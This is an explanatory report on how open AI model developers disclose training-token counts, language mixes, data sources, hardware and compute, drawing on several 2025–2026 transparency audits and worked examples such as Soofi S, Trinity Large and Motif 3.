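# What open AI models disclose about training tokens, languages and hardware, and what the figures are good for

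## What is published with an open model, and what the figures mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that the developer adjusts by running the program over a very large body of text. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights online, where anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The main website for this is Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

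Developers who release a model's weights usually also publish some account of its training, covering how much text they used, its languages and sources, which chips they trained on and for how long. Outsiders cannot read these facts directly from the weights, so for most models they have to rely on what the developer chose to disclose.

### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if the developer publishes nothing about its training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input, but still requires no information about training. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta supplies the code for running its Llama models but not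 the code for training them, and attaches restrictive licence conditions.

A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also releases the training code and either the training data or enough information to rebuild it. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in the United States, released the datasets, code, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The Swiss release *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also offers every training dataset for download.

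The clause about rebuilding the data is there because some data cannot lawfully be shared. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* therefore sorts training data by legal status. Developers must share what they are free to share, say where others can find or buy the rest, and describe in detail any data that must stay private, such as patient records. Volunteers who tried out the definition passed Pythia, T5 and an earlier OLMo, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. The definition also covers licences, so "open source" and "fully open" do not mean quite the same thing. The volunteers thought that BLOOM and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms.

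An outsider can check the published token count of a fully open model by counting the tokens, but has to trust the developer's figure for a model that is only open-weight. *OPEN-1B* (2026) goes further than most fully open releases by supplying a tool that lets users rerun a single training step and confirm that the result matches the published run bit for bit. But Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

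### Where the training facts appear

Developers publish facts about training in three places. The model card is a short structured document, usually on the model's download page, that describes what the model is, how the developer trained it and how people may use it. The technical report is a longer paper that describes how the developer built the model and gives its test scores. The code repository or dataset page contains configuration files, processing scripts and lists of data.

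Readers often need a model's paper, code repository and Hugging Face page. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) matched papers with their GitHub repositories and Hugging Face pages for 2,541 models and datasets, because papers frequently omit implementation details. For iBOT, an image model, they took the design from the paper, the training settings from the repository and the licence from Hugging Face.

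Facts can also be far apart within a single document. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports and found only one that gave the data mixture, the token count and the compute. That report, on an earlier Allen Institute model called OLMoE, gives them on pages 5, 6 and 45. The report on Mistral 7B, a widely used French model, gives none of them.

It can also be hard to tell which model a figure describes, because one report may cover several sizes of model, and a new version may or may not share its predecessor's data. In *What Carries Forward?*, an audit of 41 releases, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied earlier documentation to a later model only where the developer explicitly stated that the details still held. That seems the right rule for any reader, though it means a well-documented family can contain a poorly documented model.

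### The units: tokens, parameters, chips and operations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each often a word or part of a word; "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Different models use different tokenizers, so the same text can have a different number of tokens in each. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) reports token counts for 11.8 million short maths problems. The average problem came to 221 tokens with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 194 with that of SmolLM, a small model from Hugging Face. The whole collection is therefore about 2.6 billion tokens long with GPT-2's tokenizer and 2.3 billion with SmolLM's.

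Repetition complicates the count further. If a developer trains a model twice on a collection of one trillion tokens, the model processes two trillion tokens, but only one trillion are unique. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the data pool, which holds 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pretraining, from the data mix, which is about 6 trillion tokens drawn from that pool, with some material repeated. The larger of their two models trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its first stage. All three numbers are correct, and a careless writer could give any of them as the size of the training data.

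Mixture-of-experts models also have two parameter counts, total and active. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the active parameters (those used for each token) are a small part of the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, are active. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count is the better guide to how much arithmetic each token requires. Newer designs can need more than two figures. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model uses 8 billion parameters per token while it reads a prompt and 16 billion while it writes an answer, and it has 552 billion parameters in its main network plus 196 billion in a separate memory component.

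Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large corpus. Post-training covers the later stages that shape its behaviour and skills, for example by showing it good answers or rewarding correct solutions. DeepSeek pretrained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. That figure does not include post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into one model.

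Developers divide training into stages differently. SmolLM3's developers used 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in later stages, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) groups together as "mid-training". The total before post-training is therefore 11.2 trillion tokens, but someone asking for it might well be given only the first-stage figure.

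The chips that do this work are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Accelerator-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each ran. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to combine training data, a model with one billion parameters took 233 GPU-hours to train on 32 billion tokens. On 16 GPUs, that would take under 15 hours. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs to produce Olmo 3 Think 32B, which is nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours if every chip ran the whole time.

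A GPU-hour total depends on which jobs it includes. The experiments that *LinMix* reports used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs, used about 51,000. A developer who publishes only the hours for the final, successful run is not misreporting, but the figure will understate the GPU time it took to develop the model.

The last unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists a small experimental model with 113 million parameters and a training compute of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and derives the number of tokens from those two figures. At the usual rough rate of six FLOP per parameter per token, that gives around 9 billion tokens. A reader who has any two of parameters, tokens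 and compute can estimate the third in the same way.

Readers can also estimate the same quantity from accelerator-hours, but only by assuming a utilisation rate, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Developers also have some freedom in how they count operations. In a chart of the computation needed to run its models, DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation, and a 4-bit operation as a quarter.

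### Where the documentation habit came from

Three proposals from 2018 set the pattern for publishing such facts, mostly out of concern about bias and misuse. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) starts from the problem that a system trained on the language of some people may work badly for others. Researchers often did not say which language they had studied. Two surveys cited in the paper found this omission in between 33% and 81% of conference papers, and the unnamed language always appeared to be English. A data statement was to explain why the curators chose the texts, who had produced and labelled them, and which language and variety they were in, with a standard tag such as "en-US". If the dataset drew on older datasets, their data statements were to go in an appendix.

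*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a long list of questions for the makers of a dataset to answer, such as how many items it contains, whether it is a sample of something larger, how they obtained the material, and whether the people concerned consented. Gebru and her colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. They also stated that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains. The same caution applies to the documents that developers publish today.

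Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record describing its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. They included a section on training data but noted that it "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not want the card to force companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

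Language and data sources have long been items to document, but hardware and training hours are more recent additions. The 2018 model card has no field for either, and the datasheet's question about computing resources is about those used to collect the data. Interest in energy use is probably one reason developers began to report hardware and hours, since anyone estimating the emissions of a training run needs to know both. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) lists a Hugging Face guide to tracking and reporting carbon emissions among its resources for people who write model cards. Developers still don't all use the same form. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), one attempt at a fuller standard, calls for a model card and a separate data card.

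### Five figures and two uses

Five kinds of figure matter most for judging how a developer trained a model. Türkoğlu points out that the data mixture, the token count and the compute are useful for different questions, and one cannot replace another.

| Figure | What developers typically publish | Question a reader can try to answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | A total, such as 33 trillion | How much data did the model process? |
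| Language mix | A list of languages, or the share of the data in each | How much of the training data was in a given language? |
| Data sources | Kinds of source, named datasets or the data itself | Where did the data come from, how did the developer obtain it, and on what terms? |
| Hardware | The type of accelerator and sometimes the number | What equipment did the training need? |
| Training hours | Accelerator-hours, or days on a cluster | How long did the equipment run and, given the hardware, roughly how much compute did it deliver? |

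The question about sources is one of data provenance, and it now extends to synthetic data, meaning training data that another AI model generated.

One of the two main purposes of these figures is oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document how they trained their models, and it presumes that a model needs more oversight if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. Regulators therefore need figures that are complete enough to show whether a developer has met its duties and accurate enough to show whether a model exceeds the threshold. A twofold error in an estimate will rarely matter for a small model, but it could decide which rules apply to a model close to the threshold.

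Researchers also use the figures to compare models. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B comes close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on roughly one sixth as many tokens. Researchers can read a ratio like that as a sign of better data or methods only if they know that both developers counted the same stages of training and that the two tokenizers cut text into pieces of similar size.

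## How often open model documents give these figures

Developers of open models usually publish how much data they trained on, but much less often say which languages it was in or how much compute they used. The evidence comes from four audits, in which researchers recorded which facts they found in the public documents for a set of models or companies.

Islam and Zaman's October 2026 audit comes closest to covering the five figures. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no indicators about pretraining. The indicators come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities use to rate AI companies on how much they disclose. Islam and Zaman started from each technical report and also consulted model cards, repositories and dataset pages. A release earned a point only if its documents met an indicator's full definition,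 so the results depend a good deal on the definitions.

| Indicator | What the developer must publish | Open-weight releases that passed (of 27) | Fully open releases that passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | The amount of data used in training, to one significant figure, for each type of data such as text or images | 23 | 14 |
| Language composition | Every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, its share to two significant figures, and how the developer identified languages | 2 | 0 |
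| Compute for the final training run | A total, usually in FLOP, to one significant figure, and how the developer measured or estimated it | 0 | 2 |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips used for this particular model | 9 | 10 |
| Training time | Both the elapsed time and the hardware-hours | 1 | 1 |

Of the 41 releases, 37 passed the check for data size and 19 passed for hardware, but only two passed for compute and two for language composition. Google's Gemma 3 and three models from the French company Mistral failed for data size. OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, a 2023 model from a chipmaker, passed for compute. Llama 2 and the first Falcon models, from Abu Dhabi, passed for language composition.

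A token total is a poor sign that a developer has documented the data in other ways. Of the 37 releases that met the criterion for data size, only five also gave an adequate breakdown by language or subject area.

None of the 14 fully open releases passed on language composition. The indicator requires developers to state each language's share of the data, and publishing the data is not enough. Anyone can obtain or rebuild the data for these releases, so a reader could work out the shares by running a language-identification program over it. This is impossible for most open-weight models.

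On average, the open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 indicators and the fully open ones met 16.07. The best open-weight release scored 10, and the worst fully open one scored 14. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that some of this gap is circular, because they sorted the releases by whether training code and data were available and then awarded points for the same things. The hardware indicator gives a fairer comparison. Ten of the 14 fully open releases met it, compared with nine of the 27 open-weight ones.

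An AI model, GPT-5.6, first drafted the scores. Both authors then checked every decision against the sources, but the second checker could see the existing records, so there is no independent measure of how reliable the scores are.

### Why two audits disagree about compute

Türkoğlu's audit, from November 2026, found better disclosure of compute. He drew 40 technical reports at random from 64 linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of code for running models. Of the 40 reports, 29 gave the number of pretraining tokens, 12 gave the compute, and two described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Those two were the report on OLMoE, which also gave tokens and compute, and the report on a 2022 model called MVP, which gave neither.

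Token counts have become much more common. Among the reports Türkoğlu reviewed, six of the 14 from 2020 to 2023 gave one, compared with 23 of the 26 from 2024 onwards.

In Türkoğlu's audit, 12 of 40 (30%) passed on compute, compared with two of 41 (about 5%) in Islam and Zaman's. The samples differ, but the gap is mainly due to what each audit accepted. Türkoğlu accepted any statement of the computing resources used. The OLMoE report passed because it states that training took 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs about ten days, which comes to roughly 61,000 GPU-hours. Islam and Zaman required a total and an explanation of how the developer had arrived at it. DeepSeek-V3, the first Falcon models and GPT-NeoX all passed on compute in Türkoğlu's audit and failed in Islam and Zaman's.

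Meta's report on Llama 3.1 states a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta also published GPU-hours. Under the stricter test, Islam and Zaman still gave the release no point for compute, because the report does not explain how Meta measured or estimated the total.

This rule is reasonable because, without a method, a reader cannot tell whether a developer multiplied parameters by tokens, took readings from the chips, or stated the compute it had planned to use. But it also gives Llama 3.1 the same zero as a model whose developer published nothing about compute, even though Meta's figure is very useful to someone who only needs a rough size for the training run. The 30% is the better guide to how often a reader will find a figure to start from, while the 5% is closer to how often a developer has explained its total well enough for others to assess it.

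The audits also differ on data mixtures. Islam and Zaman judged that all 14 fully open releases, including the first OLMo, describe their data well enough for outsiders to obtain it. Türkoğlu recorded no description of the mixture for the same OLMo model. This is probably because his coders read only the report, while Islam and Zaman also looked at dataset pages and code.

His figure of two is also shaky for another reason. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the reports separately, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every passage they quoted really was in the report, but no person has checked whether they understood it correctly. On the data mixture, the two coders gave the same answer for 30 of the 40 reports. That sounds respectable, but coders who choose the same category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa,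 a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.30 for the data mixture, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64% of the reports. It was 0.81 for tokens and 0.88 for compute, so those counts are much more reliable.

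These audits may contain errors. Türkoğlu's coders found no token count in the report on Google's first Gemma models, but Islam and Zaman gave the same release a point for data size. Either the information was in another document or one of the audits is wrong.

### Model cards and papers

How much an auditor finds depends heavily on which documents they open. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured this for 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers. They first scored each model card alone, then added the papers, dataset pages, repositories and organisation pages that the card referred to, 77 documents in all.

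Their subject was ethical sourcing, which covers 20 topics such as consent, licensing, pay and energy use. For each document and topic, an AI model answered five increasingly strict questions, from whether the document mentioned the topic at all to whether it gave something an outsider could verify, such as a link or a figure. The score was the number of consecutive yes answers, starting from the first question. Two people also scored a sample of 230 cases, and the AI model's scores matched theirs about three quarters of the time.

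The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the model cards alone and 2.82 with the linked documents. Most of the improvement came from documents the publisher had listed in the card's structured metadata, such as the model's own technical paper. Checking only the card therefore misses a lot of information that is easy to find.

Xu and colleagues did not score token counts, language shares or chips, so their averages don't directly measure how well those figures are disclosed. The closest topics they scored are energy and emissions. Hugging Face model cards have a field for carbon emissions, but none of the 26 cards includes it, although some of the developers reported emissions in their papers. The average score for emissions was 0.19 on the cards alone and 1.35 with the linked documents included. Hardware and compute figures may well be easier to find in papers too, but this study doesn't show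 whether they are.

Following links also brings in mistakes, because the linked document may describe a different model. Xu and colleagues found several cases:

- The card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper that gives emissions only for the two smaller StarCoder2 models.
- The metadata for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 points to a paper on an earlier DeepSeek model.
- The cards for two older Qwen coding models link to repositories that Alibaba has since renamed and that now describe Qwen3 models.
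- Meta's card for Code Llama 34B gives 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training nine models, while the paper, which Meta later updated, gives 228.55 tonnes for 12.

Errors like these hardly changed the averages across all 26 models, but they matter much more to someone looking up a figure for one model, who could easily copy another model's number.

### How the companies behind open-weight models score

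*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, rating each company on its flagship model. Only about a third of the indicators concern how the company built the model. The rest cover other topics, including risk testing, usage policies and who uses the model, so a company's total score is only a loose guide to how well it discloses training figures. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, which makes this the best-checked of the four audits.

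Five of the companies had a flagship model with downloadable weights:

| Company | Flagship model | Overall score (of 100) | Data-property indicators met (of 5) | Compute indicators met (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 5 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each scored one point for data properties, which was for data size. IBM was the only one of the five to give an adequate language breakdown, and the only one to state the compute for its final training run.

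These five companies averaged 50 points, compared with about 35 for the eight whose flagship models were closed. That lead is entirely due to IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more prominent than IBM's, averaged about 30. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team, warns against assuming that a company that releases its weights will be open about its other practices.

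IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly all of this information. But Google, whose flagship model is closed, told the Index team that a FLOP total, combined with the number of parameters and other details, could give competitors an idea of its methods. By that reasoning, a company that releases its weights would have more reason to withhold the FLOP total, because it has already revealed the number of parameters.

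The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the Index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues published the same edition in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### Whether later releases disclose less

Islam and Zaman compared consecutive releases within ten model families. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across individual indicators, later releases lost 38 points that the previous release had earned and gained 28 new ones.

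DeepSeek's scores fell the most steadily. Its first three releases in the audit each scored 6 out of 24, followed by V3 with 5, V3.2 with 4 and V4-Flash with 3. All six passed on data size, but only V3 passed on hardware.

The first Llama scored 10, Llama 2 scored 6 and Llama 3.1 scored 8. Compared with the first Llama, Llama 2 lost seven points, including those for hardware and training time, but gained one for its language breakdown. Llama 3.1 regained the hardware point but lost the language one, so none of the three models earned both.

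A score can stay the same despite changes of this kind. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained the point for hardware and lost the one for total compute.

The decline is small for the figures that matter most here: data size, language composition, final-run compute and hardware. Later releases gained five points on these and lost eight. Only one of the eight was for data size, which Gemma 3 failed. Many of the losses on other points concern how developers filtered and cleaned their data.

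A developer can also lose a point without removing anything. Under Islam and Zaman's rule on earlier documentation, a team that kept the same practice but did not mention it would lose the point. Either way, readers cannot tell whether the old figure still holds.

The fall in the Transparency Index, from an average of 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, is weaker evidence, although it looks more dramatic. Wan and colleagues changed all but nine of the 100 indicators and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies, none of which scored above 32. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74%, and companies often reveal new information in those reports. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and Meta fell from 60 to 31.

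The most convincing evidence in the Index comes from companies that have stopped disclosing figures they once gave. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its flagship model on 1.2 trillion tokens using 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2025, it gave neither figure for its new flagship. Meta gave the type and number of its chips in 2024, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total GPU-hours.

Xu and colleagues counted large changes between neighbouring releases, meaning a rise or fall of at least three points out of five on a topic. They found 14 falls and seven rises in the model cards alone, but seven falls and 16 rises when they included the linked documents. An auditor who read only the cards would conclude that disclosure was getting worse, when on these topics it was mostly getting better.

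This is compatible with Islam and Zaman's result, since they had read the technical reports and were looking for different facts. But it is evidence against any general claim that open developers are becoming more secretive. The two audits agree about OLMo 3, whose report dropped the emissions figures given in the OLMo and OLMo 2 reports, as well as the compute total. It is safer to conclude that a figure published for one release may well be missing for the next, and that token counts are the least likely to disappear.

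All of these trends leave out the developers who publish least. Islam and Zaman normally included a model only if it had a technical report, and their Llama sequence stops at 3.1. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI notes. Türkoğlu started from 171 model designs in the transformers library but had to leave out 80 because they had no linked paper. The rates in both audits are therefore probably too high for open models as a whole.

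## Training-token counts

Developers usually report training tokens as one round figure, such as 27 trillion, but they calculate it in several steps and can stop at different ones. Two developers who trained on the same text in the same way could therefore publish different totals that are both correct.

### From raw text to a total

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model built by a publicly funded German consortium. It lists each data source with its size and how many times the team planned to use it, so a reader can follow the whole calculation of the token count.

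The first step is filtering. The Soofi team took most of its web text from datasets that Nvidia had already cleaned and sorted by quality. It kept the best tiers and dropped the medium one, and from one large German web collection it kept only the top tenth by educational quality. DeepSeek also removed auto-generated and templated pages from the web data for V4. A published total normally covers only the text that remains after filtering, so readers can't tell from it how much the developer rejected.

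The developer then decides how many times the model should see each source. This gives the size of the data pool:

tokens in the pool = sum over all sources of (tokens in the source × number of passes)

The token pool for the first phase of Soofi S's training contains 23.05 trillion tokens, but about 16.35 trillion before repetition. The team planned three passes over 427.9 billion tokens of code from web pages, which adds 1,283.7 billion tokens to the pool. Maths data from the web got four passes, and the German web collection got 8.4.

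In the final stage, training itself, the developer can count the tokens the model processes by multiplying the number of training steps by the number of tokens in each step. In its first phase, Soofi S took 794,728 steps of 25,165,824 tokens each, almost exactly 20 trillion in total, without reaching the end of its pool. In the second phase, it processed slightly more tokens than the pool contained.

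| Phase of Soofi S's pretraining | Pool, including repeats (trillions of tokens) | Processed in training (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad mixture of text | 23.05 | 20.00 |
| High-quality text | 6.30 | 6.58 |
| Long documents | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Total | 29.5 | 26.68 |

The team's headline figure of roughly 27 trillion tokens is the processed total, rounded up. It excludes another 0.30 trillion tokens from a final stage that the team ran and then discarded because it brought no clear improvement. Excluding them is sensible when describing the released model, although the chips still processed those tokens.

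Both totals include repeated tokens. In the first phase, the model processed 20 trillion tokens drawn from about 16.35 trillion tokens of raw text, so at least about 18% of the tokens processed must have been repeats. This estimate is rough because the raw figures come from the sources' dataset cards, whose publishers used different tokenizers, while the team counted processed tokens with the model's own tokenizer.

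Even an exact token count can be ambiguous, because the size of a dataset can differ from the number of tokens a model processes in training. *Think Twice*, a report on two models called Logos and Praxis, puts their shared pretraining data at exactly 804,755,808,835 tokens (*Think Twice* (2026)). But Logos took 219,280 training steps and Praxis took 191,870. If both models used the same number of tokens per step, Logos processed about 14% more tokens than Praxis. A reader needs the number of tokens per step to calculate each model's total.

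### Later stages and inherited training

Many developers add more mathematics, code and worked reasoning towards the end of pretraining, in what some call mid-training. DeepSeek's total for V4 appears to include this stage, since *DeepSeek-V4* mentions mid-training data in its description of a pretraining corpus of "more than 32T tokens". The smaller model, Flash, trained on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, Pro, on 33 trillion. The description doesn't include the number of unique tokens.

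Trinity Large, an American open-weight model, also has two totals. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data mix contained 20 trillion tokens and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. They sampled the three phases in the ratio 13:4:3, or about 11.1, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion tokens. Arcee, the developer, has also given the split as 10, 4 and 3 trillion. Both splits add up to 17 trillion, so the difference matters only for working out how much training took place in the later phases, which contained more mathematics and code.

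Pretraining totals can also include the kind of text that developers normally use in post-training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that SK Telecom blended examples of instructions and answers into the later stages of pretraining for A.X K2, a Korean model. Soofi S's first pool contains about 1.57 trillion tokens of such material. A developer that saved the same examples for post-training would probably not count them in its headline total.

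Post-training tokens are harder to count because AI models may generate much of the text during the process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of fully open models, releases the software for regenerating their mid-training and post-training data. The software is useful for repeating the method, but running it again may not produce the same number of tokens.

Token totals are also ambiguous when a developer starts from an existing model. The Chinese company Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). It then built Kimi K2.5 by training the K2 base model on about 15 trillion more. A report could give K2.5's total as about 15 trillion, which counts only the new training, or about 30.5 trillion, which includes K2's pretraining. Similarly, Falcon 3 10B's developer enlarged a model that had already trained on 14 trillion tokens, then trained it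 on 2 trillion more.

### Images and synthetic text

Models that accept images convert them into tokens too. Moonshot trained K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens of text and images mixed together (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Without a breakdown, nobody can work out how many of those tokens are text.

Google says it trained the largest version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens, but it doesn't break that total down into text and images. This is probably why Gemma 3 failed the data-size test in Islam and Zaman's audit.

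When training data includes synthetic text, the total no longer shows how much human writing the model learned from. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data for Trinity Large, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. About 1 trillion was multilingual text, and 0.8 trillion was code. A count of unique tokens would include a rewritten page as new text, even though most of its information was already in the original.

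This text would make up about 40% of Trinity Large's 20-trillion-token mix if all of it were included. But Sirovatka and colleagues report only how much text DatologyAI generated, not how much went into the mix. Dividing the 8 trillion generated tokens by the 17 trillion training tokens therefore doesn't show that 47% of the model's training was synthetic.

Microsoft trained Phi-4, a December 2024 model, on about 10 trillion tokens and is unusually clear about the share of each type of data. It says 40% of the mixture was synthetic and another 15% was rewritten web pages. The synthetic share is therefore 40% or 55%, depending on whether rewritten text counts, a difference of about 1.5 trillion tokens. A percentage is of limited use unless the developer also explains what it covers.

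Text counted as "unique" may include several rewrites of the same page. Nvidia's total of 25 trillion text tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano includes more than 3 trillion that it calls new and unique compared with the previous version. Nvidia produced 2.1 trillion new tokens by applying five rewriting prompts to web pages it already had, and these probably account for much of the "unique" text.

### Why tokens are not a fixed amount of text

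To compare how much text different tokenizers fit into a token, researchers usually divide a sample's size in bytes by the number of tokens each tokenizer produces. A higher result means the tokenizer needs fewer tokens for the same text. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three.

Most tokenizers encode English with very similar efficiency. Sirovatka and colleagues compared five, including those of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, on a sample of English web text and found a range of 4.64 to 4.84 bytes per token, a difference of about 4%. The gap was 19% for French. For Korean, the most efficient tokenizer averaged 37% more characters per token than the least efficient.

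Some newer tokenizers produce far fewer tokens even in English. SuperBPE, for example, lets a single token span several words, such as "of the". When Sirovatka and colleagues tried it, the number of tokens in English text fell by about 29%, but they found no matching improvement in the models they trained, so they kept a standard tokenizer. With SuperBPE, the same English text that counted as 17 trillion tokens would have counted as about 12 trillion.

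*Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, describes a model that uses SuperBPE. Motif trained it on approximately 12.5 trillion tokens and states which tokenizer it used for the count. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 18% more. Motif's measurements make it possible to convert both totals into bytes.

On English text, Motif's tokenizer averaged 5.68 bytes per token and DeepSeek-V4's averaged 4.73. The V4 tokenizer is the V3 one with a few special tokens added, so the same rate should apply to V3. The calculation is then:

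Motif 3: 12.5 trillion tokens × 5.68 bytes per token = 71.0 trillion bytes, or 71.0 terabytes

DeepSeek-V3: 14.8 trillion tokens × 4.73 bytes per token = 70.0 terabytes

The 18% difference has disappeared. But neither model trained only on English, and the result changes a great deal with the type of text:

| If all the training text were | Motif 3 (terabytes) | DeepSeek-V3 (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
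| English | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Code | 50.9 | 56.2 |
| Chinese | 43.9 | 62.2 |
| Korean | 66.4 | 49.4 |

A proper conversion would therefore need each developer's mixture of languages and subjects, which few publish in enough detail. The rates are also approximate, because Motif measured them on a sample of about 23 megabytes. Motif took the code and mathematics samples from datasets it also used in training, which may make its own tokenizer look slightly better than it is.

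Motif estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other four tokenizers it tested. That looks slightly too high for DeepSeek's tokenizer, which by Motif's own measurements would produce 15.0 trillion tokens if the text were all English, 14.7 trillion if it were all mathematics and 13.4 trillion if it were all code. Motif based its estimate on English, Korean and mathematics and left out code, although code is a substantial part of its data. Korean text raises the total, so the estimate may still be right if the data included enough Korean.

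Developers could avoid the tokenizer problem by publishing the size of their text in bytes. *K2-Horizon* does this for five released datasets, which total about 21.6 terabytes. A compressed file takes up much less space than the text inside it, so developers also need to say which of the two they measured.

### What developers have stated

The wording of a total often shows what kind of total it is. The examples below run from 2024 to 2026.

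| Model | Year | Stated total (trillions of tokens) | The developer's wording | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 | "15.6T text tokens" | Text only |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 | "14.8 trillion diverse and high-quality tokens" | Nearly the same tokenizer as V4, so the two totals are comparable |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 2025 | 40 and 22 | "~40T tokens" and "~22T tokens" | Includes images; Maverick is the larger model but has the smaller total |
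| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | "a total of 36 trillion tokens" | Describes a dataset that the whole family shares |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | "pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens" | Describes tokens processed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 15 | "approximately 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens" | Comes on top of K2's 15.5 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | "17 trillion tokens of a distinct 20 trillion token mix" | Separates the data available from the data processed |
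| DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | 2026 | 32 and 33 | "more than 32T diverse and high-quality tokens" | The exact wording covers both models; separate totals appear later in the report |
| Soofi S | 2026 | 26.68 | "roughly 27 trillion tokens" | Excludes a discarded stage |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 | "approximately 12.5 trillion tokens" | The tokenizer produces unusually few tokens |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 | "approximately 8.2 trillion tokens" | Includes synthetic text and some instruction-style data |

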